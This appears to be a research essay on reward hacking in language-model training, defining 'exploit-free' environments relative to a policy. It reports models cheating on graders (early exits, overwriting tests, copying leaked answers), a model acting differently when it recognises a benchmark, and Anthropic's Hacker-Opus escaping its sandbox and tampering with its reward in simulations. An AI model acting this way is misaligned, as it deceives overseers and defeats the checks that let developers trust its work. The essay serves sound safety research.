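Researchers had seen exploits appear abruptly in stronger agents before they began training language models in this way. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic response, diabetes treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They studied the effect of optimization power, their term for the effective range of policies an agent can search. They increased it mainly by enlarging the agent's neural networks.

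In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. In one traffic case, the proxy was average speed, while the true reward depended on commuting time. Smaller networks learned to merge onto the highway, slowing the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, the networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge, which kept highway traffic fast but stranded the passengers in the stopped cars.

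Stopping a car takes little skill, so a small network could presumably represent a policy that brakes and stays put. The exploit therefore existed in principle at every size, but only the larger networks learned it in training. Pan and colleagues got similar results when they strengthened agents in other ways. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. In Riverraid, longer training on one proxy raised the true reward and then lowered it.

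The growth laws may explain how a small gain in strength could produce a sudden shift. In a plain policy gradient run lasting 600 of the time units used earlier, an exploit that starts at 0.1 percent of rollouts ends at 0.25 percent, while one that starts at 0.2 percent ends at 99 percent. A developer who compared only the finished policies would see a jump between two models that began almost alike. Pan and colleagues used other algorithms and didn't test this explanation. They warn that a developer can't catch every such shift by extrapolating from the visible trend.

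Greater strength didn't always lead to hacking. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, which improved both rewards. They passed more checkpoints and so scored more points. Some agents still found an exploit, a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it survived without doing anything.

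### Changes that narrow reach

In Riverraid, honest success through skilful flying competes with an exploit. How much such competition protects a stronger model trained with GRPO depends on the grader. If a judge sometimes rejects the exploit, as in the mathematics runs, training stops favouring it once the policy's answers overall pass more often than the exploit does. If a mechanical check always accepts the exploit, training never penalises it, and its average advantage is 3 when 10 percent of all answers pass, 0.33 when 90 percent pass and 0.1 when 99 percent pass. A better policy therefore learns the early exit in the Python example more slowly, but each successful use still reinforces it unless the whole group passes.

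The protection also depends on the tasks staying the same. A developer has good reason to replace tasks that a model always solves, since the model no longer learns from them, and the replacements will be harder. According to Rogero, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that don't hack standard tasks may start hacking again on harder versions.

Developers can also train a model not to cheat. Anthropic reports that training environments designed for alignment can substantially reduce reward hacking. Such training makes the model less likely to cheat but doesn't remove its ability to, so a different prompt or further training could bring the exploits back.

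Instructions in the prompt are a weaker safeguard against exploits. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 percent with the ordinary prompt to 8.5 percent with the strictest one, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four cheated more in response to a warning. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the systems that ran the test. An instruction can thus make one exploit rarer and another more common, and the total rate doesn't show the increase.

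### Do newer models cheat less?

Rogero's September 2026 survey finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence on whether they hack more often is mixed. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally hack more often, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same trend, except among Anthropic's Claude models. *SpecBench* found less hacking overall in more capable models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same set-up.

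Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. On an ordinary benchmark, a stronger model solves more problems honestly and has less reason to cheat. *ImpossibleBench* removes that effect by using tasks that no model can pass honestly, so it comes closer to measuring what a model does when it is stuck.

Mythos Preview, the model that found two new exploits, hacked slightly less than all its predecessors on Anthropic's own test with impossible coding tasks. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the card, puts the charted rates at 37.5 percent for Mythos Preview and 45.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to hack, the rates were 20.0 and 37.5 percent. If a model also found new exploits but hacked less often in a training run, there would be fewer hacks overall but more loopholes to fix.

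The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The figures below for the Claude and Grok models come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

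| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven lowest places. OpenAI's results are a striking change from METR's finding about GPT-5.6 Sol and from July, when Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a British government test had cheated on cybersecurity tasks. But the tests differ, and the spread between developers in the table is too wide for model generation or general capability to explain. Each company's training methods seem to matter more.

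Low scores on a test may also overstate the improvement. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model took it in 34 percent of rollouts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. On a separate task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of work outside the metered function, which resembles Mythos Preview's timing exploit. These results are tentative and come from two days of work, but they suggest that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does and holds back mainly in situations that look like tests of honesty.

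Even if the rate of cheating were truly low, training would still have some cheating to reinforce. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of training rollouts, a step of 256 rollouts would contain about two cheats. If they all used the same exploit and the grader always accepted it, that exploit's exposure would be slightly above the lowest at which an exploit took off in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues. The exposure of any single exploit would be lower than this, because Gray Swan's figure covers many kinds of cheating, some of which would earn no reward. In one scenario, for instance, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using. But a long run can reinforce exploits that start from a lower exposure.

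### Exploits in production training

In August 2026, Anthropic described in unusual detail how it had tried to keep up with its own models. It had monitored reinforcement learning for unwanted behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model whose tendency to reward hack the company noticed only late in training. By spring 2026, an automated system was reviewing every environment before and during training, and people decided what to do about the ones it flagged. But the company was building environments faster than this system could vet them, and reward hacks and faulty set-ups began to appear faster than Anthropic could filter or fix them.

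In February, Mythos Preview began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It had apparently picked up the habit in environments where the prompt did include a reviewer. It also collected a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Because of these hacks, Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, before the model had learned them, and changed the environments before resuming training.

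In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, partly because of reward hacks and partly because some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs. The flags also covered broken tasks and misconfiguration, so this figure does not measure how many environments had exploits, reachable or otherwise. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. In a later assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

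Anthropic then deliberately trained a model, Hacker-Opus, in 80 real environments it knew to be hackable. The model was about as large as the company's Opus models. Monitoring had caught hacks in some of these environments during at least one real training run, and a quality review had found that a model could hack the others.

This selection closely matches the distinction between reachable exploits and exploits in principle. A hack from a real run proves that some policy reached the exploit within some budget, while a reviewer's finding proves only that the exploit exists. The finding doesn't show that the exploit is out of reach, because the reviewer may have examined the environment before any model trained in it, or monitoring may have missed the hacks. Comparing how often Hacker-Opus hacked each group would help show how many of the loopholes that reviewers find a strong policy will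 learn to use.

Hacker-Opus developed a strong drive to get high scores and would do harm to get them. In simulated cybersecurity tests, where another language model generated the results of every action, it broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward function. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

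The original model may well have had the technical skill for these attacks already, but training in the 80 environments clearly made it more likely to use such methods, even in situations it had never trained on. Cheating carried over between tasks here, as it did in *Countdown-Code*, so a developer can't estimate which exploits a policy can reach by considering each environment separately.

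## Defining "exploit-free" relative to a policy

A developer who calls an environment exploit-free has to decide which policies the claim covers. There are at least four options.

| Definition | The environment is exploit-free if |
|---|---|
| Absolute | no possible policy could exploit it |
| Starting-policy | training from a given policy, within a given budget, is unlikely to learn an exploit |
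| Whole-run | the same is true of further training from every policy that the run passes through |
| Neighbourhood | the same is true of training from every policy within a given distance of the starting one, or below a given level of capability |

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost no useful reward can meet the absolute definition if policies can be stochastic. The other three definitions are relative to a policy, and so is Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which uses a reference policy.

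The whole-run definition is stricter than the starting-policy one because developers may extend a run past its planned end, or return to a checkpoint and continue with different settings. An exploit that was out of reach at the first step may be within reach from step 200, once the policy has learned from honest tasks a skill that the exploit requires.

### Stating the claim precisely

The starting-policy definition depends on four things:

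- the policy, π₀, with the prompt and sampling settings that training will use
- the recipe, R, which covers the algorithm, learning rate, problems and rollouts per step
- the budget, N, which is the total number of rollouts
- the tolerated probability, δ

When training starts from π₀ and follows R, the environment is exploit-free relative to these four if

P(at least one exploit reaches onset within N rollouts) ≤ δ

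The probability is over the randomness of training, so δ = 0.05 means that at most 1 run in 20 would learn an exploit. The definition also needs to state a threshold for onset, such as the rise of five percentage points that Lyu and colleagues used.

This definition combines existing ideas in a new way and is not an established standard. Skalse and colleagues defined hackability relative to a set of policies and called for work on when a hackable proxy is safe in a probabilistic sense or under limited optimisation. Laidlaw and colleagues supply the reference policy, and Lyu and colleagues supply a way to measure how often a policy will collect an exploit's reward.

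The definition is useful only with a budget N and a tolerated probability δ. A language model gives every exploit a nonzero probability, so an environment with any loophole would fail if δ were zero. It might also fail if N were unlimited, since even a very rare exploit could eventually spread.

The direct test is to repeat the whole training run many times and count how often the policy learns an exploit. To show with 95 percent confidence that this happens in fewer than 1 run in 20, a developer needs 59 runs, all without an exploit. Few developers can afford that many, so they need indirect evidence, and exposure is the best-tested kind.

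### A worked certificate

The measurements of Lyu and colleagues are detailed enough to show what a certificate might look like. Before training, they sampled each starting policy 4,000 times on hard problems, with 16 attempts at each of 250 problems. Suppose a developer does the same and finds none of the 14 patterns. By the 3/n rule, the policy's combined propensity for them is below 0.075 percent, with 95 percent confidence. In the worst case the judge accepts every attempt, so at 256 rollouts per step

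exposure ≤ 256 × 0.00075 × 1 = 0.19

The certificate would state that, for this policy, these problems and a run of 300 steps with 256 rollouts per step, the exposure to these 14 patterns is at most 0.19. That bound is about a tenth of 1.92, the lowest exposure from which an exploit grew rapidly in the main runs.

To turn that limit on exposure into a limit on δ, the developer has to know how often runs with low exposure learn an exploit. Eight of the main runs on hard problems had planted patterns and exposures below 1.92, and none learned an exploit. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of 31 percent. The rate at an exposure of 0.19 is probably far lower, but eight runs are too few to show that it is below 5 percent.

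### What uses up the margin

The same 4,000 clean samples give less assurance when each training step is larger.

| Rollouts per step | Highest exposure compatible with the sample |
|---|---|
| 256 | 0.19 |
| 2,560 | 1.92 |
| 25,088 | 18.8 |

Sampling ten times as many rollouts per step removes the margin. The last row is a real case. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes steps of 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each.

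More samples can restore the margin. A tenfold margin always takes about 16 steps' worth of rollouts, which is 4,000 for the small run and about 390,000 for Xiaomi's. Sixteen steps is about 5 percent of a 300-step run, but about half of the 30 training steps in *MiMo-V2.6*'s timeline.

This calculation treats the limit of 1.92 as a number of rewards per step. Lyu and colleagues always used 256 rollouts per step, so the limit could equally be a share of rollouts, 0.75 percent. A share makes more sense if the algorithm averages its update over the whole step, because each success then has less influence in a larger step. In that case, the margin would still hold with a larger step. Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per problem can make onset earlier, which is some evidence that the limit is a count, and assuming a count is also more cautious.

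A longer run also uses up the margin. The timing formula predicts that an exploit with an exposure of 0.19 will begin near step 1,500. That is long after a 300-step run ends, but early in a 10,400-step run like the one that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The certificate no longer applies once the policy changes. The original Qwen model produced the 14 patterns so rarely that a sample of 4,000 responses would have about a 65 percent chance of containing none. Lyu and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples, 60 of which contained one of two patterns. After that, a sample of the same size would contain about 85 claims of authority, and this exploit later became much more common during training.

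The result also depends on what the developer counts as a match. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes training in which a perfectly accurate monitor removed every rollout that hacked the reward. Hacking still emerged in 4 of 10 runs. The monitor had kept failed attempts at the hack and rollouts that overwrote the test function but also solved the problem correctly. Training on those correct rollouts made overwriting more common, although none of them counted as a hack. A developer should therefore count every attempt at an exploit as a match, even in rollouts that deserved their reward.

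### How far a policy can move within a KL limit

The neighbourhood definition would allow the policy to change somewhat, provided it stays close to where it started. The usual measure of closeness is KL divergence. For each rollout from the new policy, let P be its probability under the new policy and Q its probability under the old one. The KL divergence is the average of ln(P/Q) over these rollouts, measured in nats.

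Suppose an exploit has probability q under the old policy and α under the new one. The smallest change with this effect multiplies the probability of every exploiting rollout by α/q, and that of every other rollout by (1 − α)/(1 − q). Changing the mix within either group would only add to the divergence. A share α of the new policy's rollouts has the first ratio and the rest have the second, so the average is

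KL = α ln(α/q) + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/(1 − q)]

For an exploit with a probability of one in a million, if α is 9.5 percent, the first term is 0.095 × ln 95,000 = 1.09 and the second is 0.905 × ln 0.905 = −0.09, for a total of 1 nat. If α is 76 percent, the terms are 10.29 and −0.34, for a total of just under 10 nats.

| KL limit | Highest possible rate of the exploit |
|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% |
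| 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% |
| 10 nats | 76% |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the matching formula for a policy that sometimes switches to one rare output. When α is small but much larger than q, the formula simplifies to α ln(α/q). The KL divergence needed to use an exploit grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so a KL limit does little to keep out rare exploits. Even the memory attack in the Python example, with a probability of 10<sup>−200</sup>, could rise to 2.2 percent within 10 nats, or more than five attempts per step of 256 rollouts. Ordinary training would never find that policy, but the environment would still fail because the neighbourhood includes it.

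A tighter limit could exclude the exploit, but it would also prevent useful learning. Keeping a one-in-a-million exploit below 0.75 percent of rollouts requires a limit of about 0.06 nats, but raising the share of honest solutions from 30 to 50 percent requires at least 0.087 nats.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed that training can make use of this freedom. They trained a language model while limiting its divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Under the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because the original model also tends to continue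 a silence. The same strategy worked moderately well under the 10-nat limit. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat teacher's 89 percent of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher's 85 percent of the time.

Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about the total divergence over an episode, not the average per token. At 0.001 nats per token, a rollout of 10,000 tokens reaches 10 nats. The developer must also measure divergence from the policy that the audit sampled, not from the latest checkpoint. A change of 1 nat can raise the probability of the one-in-a-million exploit to 9.5 percent. A second change of 1 nat can raise it to about 68 percent, and the policy is then nearly 9 nats from the original.

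Laidlaw and colleagues recommend χ² divergence instead. Within a χ² of 1, the one-in-a-million exploit can reach only about 0.1 percent, while honest solutions could rise from 30 to 76 percent. But χ² grows very quickly as small differences add up over a long rollout. A policy 10 nats away has a χ² of at least e<sup>10</sup> − 1, or about 22,000. If honest training moves the policy that far, a limit loose enough to allow this would also let the exploit reach 15 percent.

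### Limiting capability instead

A neighbourhood could instead contain every model up to a certain level of capability. But models of similar capability differ greatly in how often they cheat, so the developer would have to assume that each one cheats whenever it can. The natural test is to ask a model at that level to attack the environment, but the result depends on what that model knows.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* describes an automated procedure that repaired the graders of 53 graphics-chip programming tasks. After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 failed in all 159 attempts to cheat without hints, but it succeeded 81 percent of the time when it could read the grader's code. The 159 failures are also compatible with a success rate of 1.9 percent without hints, which would produce nearly five successes in a step of 256 rollouts.

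The choice of attacker matters too. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) concludes that a hackability rate "describes the tests and the attacker together". Rajan asked models for patches that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the reference fix. On the same 49 software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8 percent. Sonnet 5.5 could see part of the reference fix, which a policy in training normally could not. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0 percent.

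The capability version is therefore useful only if it specifies the attacker, its prompt, its access and the number of attempts. It is then relative to a policy, much like the starting-policy definition, but uses a deliberately hostile policy instead of the one in training.

### Why accept a relative standard?

A relative standard is useful in practice because even extensive repairs can leave loopholes. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2, a benchmark of software tasks, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes each. Rajan then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks and still found exploits in 23.

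Repairs can also make an environment reject correct work. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9 percent of the repair tests that a language model wrote rejected the reference fix. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports a similar problem on command-line tasks, where Opus 5's honest success rate after repair was 71 percent without the checks that protect legitimate solutions and 91 percent with them. A developer who tries to close every possible loophole may end up with an environment from which a policy learns less.

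On DeepSWE, another software benchmark, Rajan's attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks. But among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, Rajan confirmed only 12 as wrong, and some of those may be honest mistakes rather than exploits. One figure counts tasks and the other patches, and both are lower bounds, but they suggest that models seldom use the exploits these tasks permit.

Rajan's audit of scientific tasks separates the two kinds of exploit even more clearly. An attacking agent, with one attempt per task, exploited none of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan also corrupted the reference answers of 40 tasks in known ways and ran them through the graders, and 5 graders accepted clearly wrong answers. One accepted a map with every value multiplied by 1.34, and another accepted a table with "not a number" in place of the locations it was supposed to report. The agent had finished four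 of these five tasks without finding the flaw. None of the five graders is exploit-free under the absolute definition. Under a relative one, an engineer might reasonably repair them after a grader that a policy is already exploiting, though one failed attack is weak evidence that a run attempting each task hundreds of times won't find the flaw.

### Reuse with stronger models

The most serious objection is that an environment usually stays in use after the policy it was certified for, because developers publish environments and others train different models in them. *Avalon-M1* reports leaks in several open environments that its team had adopted. SWE-Gym exposed the correct fix in the project's saved history, and SWE-rebench V2 revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback. An earlier policy may have ignored these leaks, but a label that said only "exploit-free" would have misled the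 next developer.

A relative standard would require certifying the environment again for each new model, even if the environment hasn't changed, and naming the model on the certificate. Anthropic already requires recertification after it repairs an environment. It also recommends a comparable check to outside organisations that test its models for cybersecurity skills. Before an evaluation, the model under test should look for weaknesses in its sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision.

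Recertification before each run would at best satisfy the starting-policy definition. The whole-run definition also needs samples from later checkpoints, and Xiaomi's approach comes closer to providing them. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that its developers repeatedly sent hacking agents through the environments before training and audited rollouts throughout the run. They detected hacking in fewer than 2 percent of rollouts at every stage. But 2 percent of a 25,088-rollout step would be about 500 rollouts, so a low percentage can still include many hacks. For many of its coding tasks, a grading agent also set the reward to zero when it confirmed that a solution relied on a leaked answer, which lowers exposure even if the attempts continue.

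### Exploits missing from the audit

A certificate for 14 known exploit patterns provides no evidence about any other pattern. Every definition in the table has this problem, since an auditor can't list all exploits under the absolute definition either. But the relative standard makes the omission easier to overlook because it attaches a precise number to an incomplete list.

Developers can widen the search by attacking with a stronger model or giving a weaker one more help. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* takes the second approach. The procedure first moves the grader into a separate sandbox that the agent can't modify, and copies in only the files the grader needs. One model, the hacker, then reads the grader's code and looks for an exploit. Another, the fixer, repairs the flaw, and the hacker attacks the repaired version. Before accepting a repair, the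 procedure replays known honest solutions and has a model solve the task from scratch.

One software task shows why a single round of attack and repair isn't enough. The hacker disabled a library function that the grader used to compare results, so the fixer wrote an independent one. The hacker then found a way to overwrite that function, and the fixer moved the checks into the test itself. Later, the hacker made up answers to the test cases, skipped tests and exited early. After all the repairs, Opus 5 failed to exploit the grader in three out of three attempts, even with access to its code. It succeeded in three out of three against a version whose developers had collected many attacks before making one repair.

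The loop used GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model than Opus 5, to repair 102 command-line tasks.

| Opus 5's knowledge | Success before repair | Grader moved to its own sandbox | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Publicly known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

So a weaker model can find many of the holes that a stronger one would use. Moving the grader was especially effective against publicly known exploits, but an attacker that can read the repaired grader still usually succeeds. Across three benchmarks, Opus 5 exploited 295 tasks without hints before the repairs. After the repairs, it failed all three new attempts on 201 of those tasks. This is progress, but three failures on one task are compatible with a success rate as high as 63 percent.

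Attacks of this kind don't replace ordinary samples from the policy, which can also catch accidental exploits.

### Known holes that are cheap to close

For some loopholes, working out whether the policy can reach them takes more work than removing them. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in training copied correct solutions from a project's saved history and from leftover build files. The developers responded with repairs that don't depend on which model comes next. They deleted the history, the build files and other copies of the source code. They also protected the test files and restored them before grading, so that an agent's changes to them couldn't affect the score.

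A developer who uses a relative standard can still fix such holes. The developer should fix every known hole that is easy to close, whatever its exposure, and use exposure to rank the harder repairs. Each repair should then be confirmed by running the old exploit against it and checking that an honest solution still passes. In one of Rajan's repair experiments, a language model judged that new tests had fixed 7 of 8 hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one fix.

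A developer can sometimes close a class of exploits to every policy, however capable. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) proposes checking each requirement of a task against evidence that the agent can't write, and giving a reward only if every check passes. Its example is an agent that replaces a leaked security key. The agent must not open other services' secrets or print the new key, and it must check everything that uses the old key before cancelling it. A check of only the final state would miss violations of all three rules, but a protected record of the agent's actions can reveal them. If the record is protected, even a stronger model gains nothing by forging a test report, though it could still exploit a missing requirement.
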